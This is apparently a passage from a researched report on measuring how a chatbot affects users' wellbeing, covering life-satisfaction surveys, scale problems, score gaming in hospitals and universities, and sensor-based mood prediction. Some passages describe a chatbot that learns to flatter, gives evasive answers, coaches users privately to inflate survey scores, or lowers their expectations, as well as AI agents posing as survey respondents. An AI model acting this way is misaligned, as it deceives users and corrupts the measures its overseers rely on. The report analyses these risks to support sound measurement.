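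The signal would be much weaker, though. A 2.5-point increase that lasts an hour adds only about 0.16 points to the average of a 16-hour day, so a company would need a very large sample to detect it.

Better timing of the prompts wouldn't recover answers from people who ignore them, or stop users from changing how they use the scale. It would also miss harms to friends and family, and any harm that appears after the prompts end. Even a perfect average of someone's momentary feelings would measure only affective wellbeing.

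## Life-satisfaction surveys

Someone can be in a good mood most of the day and still think their life is going badly. Prompts about momentary feelings can't measure this, so survey researchers ask people to judge their lives as a whole.

### The questions and the OECD's advice

The OECD's recommended question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer with a whole number from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of the update to its guidelines, recommends reporting both the average and the share of people who answer 4 or lower. The average alone can hide many low scores. For example, ten people who all answer 6 have the same average as a group in which five answer 9 and five answer 3.

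Gallup uses a different question, the Cantril ladder, and the *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by the results. People imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. The Pew Research Center has also asked people which step they were on five years ago and which they expect to reach in five years. *Political Differences in Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction*, which analyses Pew's data, notes that the ladder correlates highly with a longer questionnaire, the Satisfaction With Life Scale. On that scale, people rate their agreement with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, and the ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35.

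The 2025 update cuts the OECD's core set from five questions to three, which take about a minute to answer. They cover life satisfaction, how worthwhile people find what they do, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. The OECD moved three questions about yesterday's feelings out of the core, partly because feelings on one day are a weak guide to any one person's wellbeing, so these questions need very large samples. For wellbeing surveys in general, it recommends asking at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000 or more, at least once a year. A survey with room for only one question should ask about life satisfaction.

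Samples of that size are better suited to comparing countries than to comparing versions of a chatbot. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and the average answers for two versions differ by 0.04 points, the company needs about 40,000 answers per version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Reliability and later behaviour

People often give a different number when they answer the same question again. Replication Index, a research blog, puts the typical reliability of a single question about oneself at about 0.6, give or take 0.2. The Satisfaction With Life Scale is more reliable, with correlations above 0.8 between answers a month apart. With a reliability of 0.6 and an SD of 2, the random error in one answer has an SD of about 1.3 points. The company therefore can't conclude much from one user's drop from 7 to 6, but the random error in the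 average of 5,000 answers has an SD of only about 0.02 points.

The answers also predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for between 20 and 34 years. They tested whether satisfaction with one's home, partner, job or health predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the satisfaction rating predicted better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. Most of the margins were small. In Germany, the satisfaction model explained 9.1% of the variation in moving house, and the model using economic and social facts explained 8.9%.

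These ratings covered particular parts of life, so the results are better evidence that people can put feelings on a numerical scale than that the whole-life question works. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes two older studies of satisfaction with life as a whole. In one, people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over 20 years. The other linked adolescents' life satisfaction to their later incomes. Such links make it hard to dismiss the answers as noise, but they don't establish that a chatbot that raised someone's answer by a point would also lower that person's risk of suicide.

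### Question order, survey mode and wording

Americans' average position on the ladder began its largest rise in three years of daily Gallup interviews on 6 April 2009, when Gallup changed its questionnaire, though nothing remarkable had happened to Americans that day. Based on the usual relationship between income and ladder scores, a rise that large would have required national income per person to more than double.

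Deaton, in *Financial crisis and well-being*, traces the error to questions about politics that interviewers had been asking just before the ladder question. From January 2009, Gallup dropped the political questions for a random half of its respondents, who then placed themselves about 0.6 of a step higher than the other half. Unemployed people were about 0.8 of a step below people with full-time jobs, so Deaton calculates that three quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much as the political questions did. In April, Gallup began asking people, between the political questions and the ladder, whether they were satisfied with their personal life that day, and the gap fell to less than 0.1 of a step.

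The error also made Americans appear to have more than recovered from the financial crisis by spring 2009. After Deaton corrected for question order, their average score was still below its January 2008 level at the end of 2010. Asking other questions in between didn't fully remove the effect of the political questions. About 16 questions after the ladder, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living.

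An effect of 0.6 is 15 times the 0.04-point difference between chatbot versions in the earlier example. The OECD advises placing wellbeing questions near the start of a survey and never straight after an emotional subject. A survey that appears at the end of a chat can't follow this advice, because the chat can affect the answers just as a preceding question would. Randomly assigning users to versions doesn't solve the problem, because if one version tends to end on a cheerful note and the other on a practical one, the two groups answer in different contexts.

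How people take the survey also affects their answers. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that people tend to give lower scores online than to an interviewer, though the difference may be small. A company that replaced phone interviews with a form in its app might therefore see reported satisfaction fall because of the switch alone.

The ladder question also makes people think about status. In an experiment, 1,581 British adults answered differently worded versions of the question and then described what the top of the scale meant to them. For the original ladder, 17.3% of their words concerned power or money, compared with 11.3% without the image of a ladder and 7.0% when "top" and "bottom" were removed as well. A chatbot that helped someone leave a prestigious job for a calmer one might therefore lower their position on the ladder, even if they were glad they had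 moved. Fewer than a third of people wanted to be on the top step of the original ladder, so a company that pushed everyone towards 10 would be aiming at something most people say they don't want. The average preferred step was 8.4, compared with 8.9 without the ladder image.

### Whether the steps are equal

An average of life-satisfaction scores treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, and one person's 7 as equal to another's. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, this requires each one-point change to reflect the same change in how people feel, and each number to mean the same thing to different people and at different times.

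Unequal steps can change which of two groups looks happier. These are invented answers from 100 users of each of two chatbot versions, on a three-point scale used in a long-running American survey:

| Answer | Users of version A | Users of version B | Usual label | Alternative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Pretty happy | 50 | 75 | 2 | 3 |
| Very happy | 30 | 15 | 3 | 4 |

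With the usual labels, version A scores higher than version B, by 2.10 to 2.05. The alternative labels make the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" twice as large as the next one, and B then scores higher, by 2.95 to 2.90, even though users' answers and the order of the options haven't changed. Version A has 15 more very happy users but also 10 more unhappy ones, so B scores higher whenever the lower step is more than 1.5 times the size of the upper one. If A had more very happy users and fewer unhappy ones, it would score higher with any labels that kept the options in order.

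Bond and Lang (2019) go further in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, noting that people who give the same answer may still differ in how happy they are. Suppose true happiness, h, follows a bell curve among the users of each version, with a mean of 0.1 and an SD of 1 for version A, and a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.2 for version B. Version A has the higher average. Replacing each person's h with e^h keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The average becomes e^(mean + SD²/2), which is about 1.82 for A and 2.05 for B, so B now has the higher average. If the answers reveal only the order, we can't tell from them whether h or e^h is the right measure of happiness. Bond and Lang conclude that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness are unlikely ever to hold, and they found that the data did not meet those conditions in nine prominent areas of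 happiness research.

### How far the scale has to bend

Their argument is mathematically sound, but they treat every way of stretching the scale as equally believable. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should instead ask how close the steps between people's answers are to equal.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examined one of Bond and Lang's examples, the claim that economic growth has not made Americans happier on average. As national income rose between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell, the first about 2.11 times as fast as the second. Average happiness therefore rises with income only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even treating "pretty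 happy" and "very happy" as the same answer, the most extreme relabelling possible, didn't produce a statistically significant rise (p = 0.13).

Bond and Lang found significant reversals because their method lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider this speculative, since the data contain no information about that variation. In German survey data, they found that reversing the effects of standard variables was impossible or implausible in almost every case.

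The most thorough test so far is by Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. They measure how uneven a set of labels is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring labels by the largest standard deviation possible. The score is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The alternative labels in the table score 0.33, the labels at which the two versions tie score 0.2, and the labels at which growth stops lowering American happiness score about 0.36.

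In Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments, many people used scales almost linearly, and very few departed far from linearity. They then reran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contain about 28,000 estimates. Roughly 25% of published results could change sign under some plausible relabelling, and about 60% could if any relabelling was allowed. Precise estimates were much more robust. About 95% of those originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the labels. Results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile, and so were comparisons of effect size, such as how much extra income would make up for losing a job.

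The dispute therefore leaves life-satisfaction data usable, but a quarter is a large share of a literature that governments use. A company testing an update will probably be measuring small effects, which leave the least room for error, so it should check the whole distribution of answers before trusting the average. If the new version has at least as many people as the old version at or above every score from 1 to 10, and more at some score, relabelling the answers can't reverse the result. Comparing medians would also avoid the problem, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. But with only eleven possible answers, the median rarely changes, which is one reason the OECD prefers the mean.

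Kaiser and Oswald's results offer some further reassurance that the steps on the satisfaction scale are equal, since the chance of leaving a job or a home fell in a nearly straight line as reported satisfaction rose. But this supports equal steps only if the chance of leaving rises steadily with actual unhappiness. People might instead tolerate a lot of unhappiness and then suddenly leave, in which case a straight line would be a sign of uneven steps.

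### Differences in how people use the scale

Even if the steps on each person's scale are evenly spaced, one step may represent more satisfaction for some people than for others. One person may save 9 and 10 for once-in-a-lifetime joy, while another gives a 9 to any good year.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) use calibration questions, which should have the same correct answer for everybody, to detect differences in how people use the scale. The OECD (2025) cites their work as a way of dealing with the problem without discarding the data. For example, Ana and Ben could each rate the same descriptions of a fairly bad life and a fairly good one. Ana rates them 4 and 6, and Ben rates them 2 and 8. If Ana then gives her own life a 6 and Ben gives his an 8, both are placing themselves level with the fairly good life. Their lives may be going equally well, even though their raw answers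 differ by two points. The correction is less reliable if people interpret the same description differently.

Such habits matter less to a company that assigns users to versions at random than to a government comparing countries. Each version gets a similar mix of people like Ana and Ben, so their differences roughly cancel out. This holds only if using the chatbot doesn't change these habits.

### Adaptation and response shift

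People's life-satisfaction scores can drift back towards their old level after their lives change. Someone who gets a pay rise may be delighted in March and feel much as before by Christmas. This is called adaptation, and it can be a real change in how the person feels. A score can also return to its old level through response shift, in which the person changes the standard they use to answer, so the two are easy to confuse.

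Deaton's data appear to show adaptation. Worry and stress rose steeply in 2008, peaked around the time the stock market hit bottom, and had almost returned to their earlier levels by mid-2010, when many people were still out of work. Comparisons between countries also suggest adaptation. Average ladder scores rise closely with the logarithm of national income per person (r = 0.83), while the share of people who report a lot of happiness yesterday is only weakly related to it. Deaton concludes that feelings adapt to circumstances in the long run and that judgements of life as a whole adapt less, if at all. This is a good reason to include life satisfaction when judging a chatbot over several years, since average daily mood might return to normal even if users' lives had become much worse.

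Those judgements depend on a standard, however. The OECD notes that people may answer by picturing what they consider an appropriate life and comparing their own with it, whether or not they realise they are doing so. In a very simple model,

answer = 5 + life − standard

A woman whose life is at 6 and whose standard is at 5 answers 6 on a life-satisfaction survey. Over the next year, her chatbot helps her find a better job and make two close friends, which brings her life up to 8. It also shows her possibilities she had never considered, and her standard rises to 7. Her life is still one point above her standard, so she answers 6 again, and the company concludes that the chatbot did nothing for her.

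One of the OECD's optional questions can help by asking people how satisfied they were with their life one year ago. Judging last year's life by this year's standard, the woman would say 4, although at the time she said 6. The two-point gap equals the rise in her standard, and the difference between 4 and her current 6 reflects the real improvement. But faulty memory could produce the same gap, because people who believe they have made progress may remember the past as worse than it was. The question is therefore more useful for identifying a possible response shift than for correcting it.

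The standards people use to judge their lives have always changed, usually slowly and for reasons that survey designers don't control, but a chatbot can change them within weeks. When it talks with people about their salaries, marriages and bodies, it influences whom they compare themselves with. Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot doesn't remove this shift, because the chatbot causes it. A lower score also isn't always a bad sign. A man who asks whether it is normal for his wife to read all his messages may be less satisfied with his life after an honest answer, at least for a while. A system trained to raise satisfaction could learn to give him an evasive answer instead, such as that every couple is different.

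### Answers that don't come from people

Having a language model fill in surveys would be faster and cheaper than surveying people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries. The models reproduced broad patterns, such as the links with income and health, but were less accurate for countries poorly represented in their training data.

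Better predictions wouldn't make such a model useful for judging an update. If it predicts satisfaction from age, income, health and country, and the update changes none of these, its prediction will stay the same however the update affects people. If the company also feeds in people's chat logs, the method becomes another text classifier, with the same weaknesses.

Researchers receive other synthetic answers without knowing it. Online surveys often pay participants, which gives fraudsters a reason to automate their responses. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The OECD recommends screening for people who give the same answer to every question. This catches bored respondents but would miss an agent that keeps its invented life story consistent.

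A few fake respondents can distort a survey's average. If 100 of 2,000 respondents are agents that always answer 9, and the other 1,900 average 6.4, the survey will report about 6.53. That error is three times the difference the company is trying to detect between versions.

Harder puzzles are unlikely to keep AI agents out for long, because models keep getting better at solving them. Establishing who is answering is safer. A statistical office can pick households from an address register and send an interviewer, which is slow but hard to fake. A company can survey its own users, as Anthropic has done with Claude's, and invite only accounts with a long history. But if people let agents handle their forms and emails, a chatbot may answer questions about its own effect on its user.

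### Raising the answers without improving lives

People rate their own lives in a life-satisfaction survey, so there is no classifier for the chatbot to fool. Scores can still be wrong if some respondents are fake or if, as with prompts about mood, the chatbot asks when users feel good. Users may also answer more generously if they like the chatbot, and staff whose bonuses depend on the average could coach users on how to respond.

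The average also depends on who replies. A warmer chatbot could raise the average just by making the users who like it more willing to reply. The company would need to follow up with people who don't reply and people who have stopped using the product.

Response shift is the most worrying way this measure could mislead. Even if every user answered sincerely and there were no fake respondents, the average could rise because the chatbot had taught users to expect less. The survey would also miss harm to other people, such as the children of a man who now spends every evening with the chatbot.

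## What happened when satisfaction scores carried rewards

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys in which nobody gained from a higher score, but hospitals and universities have used satisfaction ratings for years to help decide pay, promotions and reputations. Their surveys cover a doctor or a course rather than a whole life, but they provide the nearest real evidence of what happens when people's own reports become targets.

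### Patient satisfaction in American health care

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals partly according to a patient survey called HCAHPS. Private health plans also use patient surveys to help set some doctors' pay.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Participants rated their health care from 0 to 10 and answered four questions about how well their doctors communicated. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for health, income, insurance, earlier medical spending and other factors. In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 8.8% higher health spending, 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs and 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. In the subsample with mortality records, the most satisfied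 patients had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients often request scans or drugs of little medical benefit and that doctors often agree, which makes patients more satisfied but exposes them to side effects and overtreatment. If so, the score rose by the fifth of the five routes, sacrificing what is unmeasured, because the patients really were pleased and the harm came after the survey.

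The mortality result is less certain than the spending results. If harmful care rose steadily with satisfaction, patients in the two middle quarters should have been noticeably more likely to die than the least satisfied, but their risk was hardly higher. Very ill people may also depend on their doctors more and rate them more generously. The most satisfied patients did report better health on average, and excluding the patients in the worst health widened the mortality gap to 44%. But with other factors held equal, people who called their health "poor" were more likely to be highly satisfied than people who called it "excellent", so illness could still explain part of the gap.

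Nobody's pay depended on these answers, either, so the study can show that satisfied patients sometimes do worse, but not that rewarding satisfaction harms them. An earlier study that Fenton and colleagues cite comes closer, finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain, a typical example of care that patients like but seldom need.

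Fear of this effect changed how Medicare pays hospitals. HCAHPS included three questions about pain management, and critics worried that hospitals would prescribe opioids to get better answers from patients. The American Hospital Association (AHA) urged Medicare's administrators to suspend the questions from payment scoring. In July 2016, the administrators proposed doing so while continuing to collect and publish the answers, according to the AHA's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change* (2016). They adopted the change later that year. The AHA represents hospitals, whose income was at stake, and it described a concern, not a demonstrated effect. The change removed the payment tied to these questions but kept the answers for monitoring. Hospitals still faced some pressure to improve the answers because they care about published scores.

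Satisfaction often goes with good care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes research by Tsai and colleagues, who found that major surgery cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction ratings. This was largely because patients needed less care afterwards and fewer returned to hospital. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites another study that linked satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used 2010–2011 data from the same national survey as Fenton and colleagues, and reports that better health and higher spending both predicted higher satisfaction.

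These findings are compatible. A nurse who explains which pills to take at home pleases the patient and prevents a readmission, while a doctor who orders a pointless scan also pleases the patient. Both raise the satisfaction score, so the effect of rewarding it depends on which is easier to supply, and explaining things properly takes longer than ordering a scan.

### Student evaluations of professors

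Universities use student ratings to help decide whom to hire and promote. It is hard to check whether the ratings identify good teachers when students choose their own courses, because strong students may choose certain professors. Two institutions assigned students at random, which allowed a better test.

At the US Air Force Academy, all sections of introductory calculus have the same syllabus and exam. Each professor marks a different exam question for all the students, so a lenient marker can't favour their own. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) estimated how much each professor improved students' results in calculus and in later compulsory courses that build on it, such as aeronautical engineering. Professors whom students rated highly tended to produce better results in calculus and worse results later. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked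 sixth in the students' ratings.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern among students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The researchers measured teachers' effectiveness by their students' grades in later courses. A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile.

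| Students' results in | Rank correlation with ratings, Air Force Academy | Change in rating for a teacher 1 SD better, Bocconi |
|---|---|---|
| The professor's own course | 0.36 | +0.24 SD |
| Later courses | −0.31 | about −0.5 SD |

These relationships are across teachers, so they are equivalent to the correlation across chatbot versions that a company needs and seldom has. If −0.31 is treated as an ordinary correlation, the earlier formula implies that the highest-rated of 100 calculus professors would be about 0.8 SD worse than average at preparing students for later courses. But a professor who is one SD better raises a student's later results by only 0.05 SD, so choosing the top-rated professor over an average one would lower those results by only about 0.04 SD.

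Braga and colleagues think that good teachers make students work hard, and that students rate a course by how it felt, including the effort. Two findings fit this explanation. Ratings were closer to teachers' actual effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students, who presumably found the work less painful. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although they were supposed to be judging the whole course. Carrell and West suggest another possible explanation, that less experienced professors stick more closely to the exam material, which all the professors see in advance. This would fit the finding that students of senior professors did worse in calculus but better afterwards.

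On either account, this is another example of the fifth route, because the ratings omit what students will need next year. The ratings did retain information about the current course, and students' enjoyment of a class has some value in itself. Neither study observed professors changing their teaching to get higher ratings, but both show the kind of teaching a university would favour if it promoted people on ratings alone. Similarly, a chatbot that makes a student work through a proof could receive lower ratings than one that supplies the answer.

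### Coaching students before a survey

In Britain, the National Student Survey asks final-year students to rate their courses, and newspapers use the results in university league tables. In 2008, a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University in London urging psychology students to give high ratings, saying that a poor ranking would make their degrees less valuable to employers. The public body that funded English universities removed the department's results from that year's survey.

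This was the second route, changing what people express. The course didn't improve, and the students' opinion of it presumably didn't change. The case shows that respondents can have their own reasons to inflate a score, since the students would also have gained from a better ranking. Users who feared that a company would withdraw their favourite version of a chatbot might likewise report being happier than they were. We can't tell from one recording how common coaching was, and a survey with a few coached departments could still be informative about the others.

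### The case against maximising national happiness

The economists Frey and Stutzer (2008) argue in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* that a national happiness index would give both governments and respondents reasons to distort it. They think surveys capture happiness well enough to be useful, and they want governments to publish the results, but they object to governments trying to maximise the total.

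Their model of government explains why. Politicians care to some extent about voters' happiness, but also about their own private benefits and their party's ideology, and they need enough votes to stay in office. They will maximise happiness only when, roughly, they are in danger of losing and what wins votes also makes people happy. At other times, they may find it more attractive to improve the index than to improve people's lives.

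*Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) lists ways a government could manipulate its happiness score. It could leave prisoners out of the survey and include tourists, or follow up with people who hadn't replied in prosperous areas but not in areas of high unemployment. These methods change who is measured, which is the third route. The government could also reorder the questions. Gallup caused a 0.6-step drop by asking Americans about politics first, which suggests how much this might achieve. As a last resort, the government could adopt a different official measure of happiness.

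Respondents can misreport their happiness without penalty, since nobody can check. Frey and Gallus imagine a left-wing voter under a right-wing government who claims to be less happy than she is. She has little to gain strategically, because her answer would barely affect a national average, but she might do it as a protest. The incentive is stronger in an example from Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, where a government divides money between regions according to how happy their residents are. People in every region would then gain by understating their happiness. Stutzer knows of no method of asking about wellbeing under which respondents do best by answering honestly.

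### Evidence of distortion, and the replies

There is good evidence that governments distort important statistics. Frey and Stutzer describe governments that stopped counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, which lowered the official unemployment rate. When European countries had to keep their budget deficits within 3% of national income to adopt the euro, several used accounting tricks to qualify, most notably Greece and Italy. Frey and Gallus add Argentina's inflation figures as another example.

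None of these is a happiness index, and Frey and Gallus give no example of a government that has manipulated one. Their conclusion that an index can no longer be trusted once it becomes a policy goal is therefore a prediction. It is probably too sweeping, because even an unemployment rate that leaves some people out can still rise in a recession. But the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, since officials have much less reason to cheat on a figure that only informs public debate than on one that determines budgets. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) also argues that measures such as national income are harder to distort than a happiness index, and that constitutional rules could reduce the distortion but not eliminate it.

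Stutzer was replying to economists who want governments to fund the projects that produce the most happiness per pound. They concede that people can lie about their life satisfaction and that the design of a questionnaire can change the answers, but they argue that life satisfaction is still the best overall measure available. It is cheap to measure, people understand it, and it is related to how they choose and vote. Ideally, these economists would test policies in controlled experiments, which would remove some opportunities for manipulation. An official who alters the question order changes the answers of both the group that gets the policy and the group that doesn't, so the difference between the groups may stay the same.

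Other supporters of these surveys are more cautious. In Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* (2019), Dan Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and their co-author call on governments to collect wellbeing data routinely, but say the measures aren't yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. Stutzer would use wellbeing surveys as one of several inputs to policy rather than as a performance target, partly so that people keep answering honestly. Frey and Gallus also recommend using many indicators, because manipulating them all at once is harder. These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and differ mostly on how directly a score should determine a decision.

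One objection would apply even if nobody distorted the scores. Stutzer complains that a government maximising reported happiness treats citizens as "metric stations", which supply readings but have no say. He cites an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, some of which chose development projects by a direct vote while others left the choice to representatives. The projects were much the same, but villagers who had voted were far more satisfied with them. A company that adjusts a chatbot to make its users happier without telling them may be giving up a similar benefit.

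### What is different about an AI system

A professor learns very little from ratings about which changes to make. If ratings on a 0–10 scale have an SD of 2, the average from a class of 20 has a standard error of about 0.45 points, which is too large to detect the effect of a small change to one lecture. Now suppose a company with 300 million users tries 1,000 variations of its chatbot in one day, each on 300,000 people. If a tenth of them answer a survey question, the standard error for each variation is about 0.012 points, small enough to detect many differences of 0.04 points. Within a day, the company could find a trick that raises the score, without anybody intending to mislead or understanding why the score had risen, and it could repeat the search the next morning.

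Coaching by a chatbot would also be harder to notice. The Kingston staff spoke to a group, and one recording was enough to expose them. A chatbot talks to each user alone and can choose different words every time, reminding one person how far they have come this year and another how much worse things could be. Doctors also see patients in private, but each doctor has to work out individually what pleases patients, and a doctor who harms them can lose the right to practise.

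The company has one advantage over most hospitals and universities because it can assign people to versions at random and follow them for as long as they agree to take part. At the Air Force Academy, the ratings alone didn't show a problem. Carrell and West found it only when they looked at how the same students did in their later courses.

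## Passive sensing with phones and wearables

Phones and watches record behaviour all day without requiring people to answer a survey. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to infer mood and mental health from how people move, sleep and use their devices. If this worked well, the chatbot company could track these before and after an update for every user who agreed to share their data.

### From raw signals to a predicted score

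A phone or wearable collects raw signals, such as GPS coordinates, movement, heart rate, calls and screen unlocks. Software reduces these to summaries called features, such as hours of sleep, daily steps or the share of time spent at home. One common feature, location entropy, measures how evenly someone divides their time between places. It is calculated as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of time spent in each place. Someone who splits their time equally between home and work scores 0.69, while someone who spends 90% of it at home and 10% at work scores 0.33.

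Researchers then train a model to predict questionnaire answers from the features. Most use a depression questionnaire from the PHQ family, which asks how often problems such as having little interest or pleasure in doing things have bothered a person over the past two weeks. Some use momentary ratings instead. The trained model can predict a score for someone who hasn't answered any questions.

A model trained on self-reports to estimate wellbeing from phone or wearable data reproduces the errors in those reports, although its score may look more objective than a survey. If men understate their distress on the questionnaire, the model will learn to underestimate distress in people who behave like those men. Testing it against more questionnaire answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the new answers would contain the same error.

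### StudentLife and the studies that followed

The best-known early study, *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014), followed only 48 students from a smartphone programming class at Dartmouth College for a ten-week term. The app used the microphone to detect nearby conversation without recording it, and inferred sleep from darkness, stillness, silence and a locked phone. Its estimates of sleep duration were accurate to within about half an hour. Students who slept less had more symptoms of depression, with correlations of −0.36 at the start of term and −0.38 at the end. Students who had fewer daytime conversations also had more symptoms, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.39.

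With about 38 students in a comparison, only correlations of at least 0.32 are statistically significant, so any significant result was bound to look fairly strong. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants and found weaker correlations with depression, −0.25 for distance travelled and 0.10 for time spent at home. Even these correlations may be overstated, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of research on undergraduates, rated the evidence from every study it selected as very low quality.

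### Tests on new people and new years

A model is useful to the company only if it works for people it wasn't trained on. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied the same procedure to 57 students and to 5,262 people across the United States, all of whom tracked their mood with the MindDoc app. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 students at an American university each spring term from 2018 to 2021. They used the data to test 18 algorithms for detecting at least mild depressive symptoms from the previous four weeks of behaviour.

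The largest recent model, SensorFM, comes from Google, which sells Fitbit and Pixel watches. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) pretrained it on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million users. They hid parts of each day's record and trained the model to fill them in, which required no questionnaires. They then trained simple models to predict health outcomes from SensorFM's summary of each person's data, using three studies with 13,985 participants in total.

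The table compares these results with simple baselines. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with symptoms above a randomly chosen person without them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy among people with symptoms and its accuracy among people without them. On both measures, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Test | Measure | Sensor data | Baseline |
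|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues: 57 students | AUC | 0.82 | 0.60 (demographics) |
| Müller and colleagues: 5,262 people across the US | AUC | 0.57 | 0.59 (demographics) |
| Xu and colleagues: same students, later weeks | Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| Xu and colleagues: a year left out of training | Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| Narayanswamy and colleagues: people left out of training | AUC | 0.73 | 0.65 (demographics) |

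In the national sample, GPS data predicted depression slightly worse than demographic facts did. When Müller and colleagues trained separate models for narrower groups, such as young women, the average AUC was only 0.52. This weakens the explanation that GPS data worked better for the 57 students because people on one campus lead similar lives, which makes unusual behaviour stand out. Chance may have inflated the students' result.

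The GLOBEM figures slightly overstate performance because they are for whichever algorithm did best in each test. The algorithm that scored 0.69 on the same students' later weeks scored 0.50 on a year left out of training, no better than guessing. Newer methods have improved only a little on this benchmark. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe two weeks of a student's behaviour in words and then predict symptoms from the description alone. For students in a year left out of training, its average error was 1.22 points on a depression scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.34 for linear regression. Their main comparison doesn't include the error from guessing the same number for everyone. Always guessing 1 on this scale might not do much worse, since about half of GLOBEM's weekly answers are at 2 or below on the full 12-point questionnaire, of which the depression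 scale is half.

There is less evidence about how well these measures work in new places. According to *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026), many smartphone studies of mood still rely on small groups or groups of similar people, often from a single region.

SensorFM's results are the most encouraging, because it clearly beat a demographic baseline among thousands of people. Its predictions correlated at 0.45 with scores on the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression scale, compared with 0.30 for demographics alone. Pretraining on large datasets seems to improve health predictions more generally. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), which used tens of millions of participant-weeks of behavioural data from wearables, reports strong results across a range of health conditions.

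But SensorFM probably works partly by detecting people's circumstances. Its summaries predicted age with a correlation of 0.92 and whether someone had a job with an AUC of 0.91. The demographic baseline included age, sex, race and body mass index but not employment or disability, which are both related to depression. A fuller baseline would probably have narrowed the gap. Like the text models that partly detected counties' prosperity, SensorFM could miss a change in how people feel.

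### Tracking change within one person

Almost all of these results are about differences between people, but the company wants to know whether the same people feel better after an update. People who go out a lot may be less depressed than people who stay at home, but that doesn't mean a given person feels worse in a week when they go out less.

Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies that followed this relationship within individuals, and the results differed too much to combine. The mental health paper *OAK-Mind* (2026) describes similarly mixed findings. In one study, time spent at home was associated with later depressive symptoms. In another, changes in a person's phone and social-media use had mostly small, non-significant links with later depression, anxiety and isolation.

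Sensors also have less change to detect within each person than comparisons between people suggest. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) followed students week by week and found that stable differences between them accounted for 53% to 91% of the variation in the health outcomes. The highest figure was for a watch-recorded measure of heart-rate variability, which leaves at most 9% of its variation for changes within a student from week to week.

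A model can therefore appear to track someone's mood when it is only recognising the person. For the test on later weeks, Xu and colleagues trained each algorithm on the first 80% of every student's data. A student who had symptoms in most of those weeks would probably have them in the remaining weeks too, so an algorithm that recognised her habits could predict her answers without detecting any change. This may explain much of the 0.69 score. When they trained on one year and tested on the same students in another, the best algorithm scored only 0.57.

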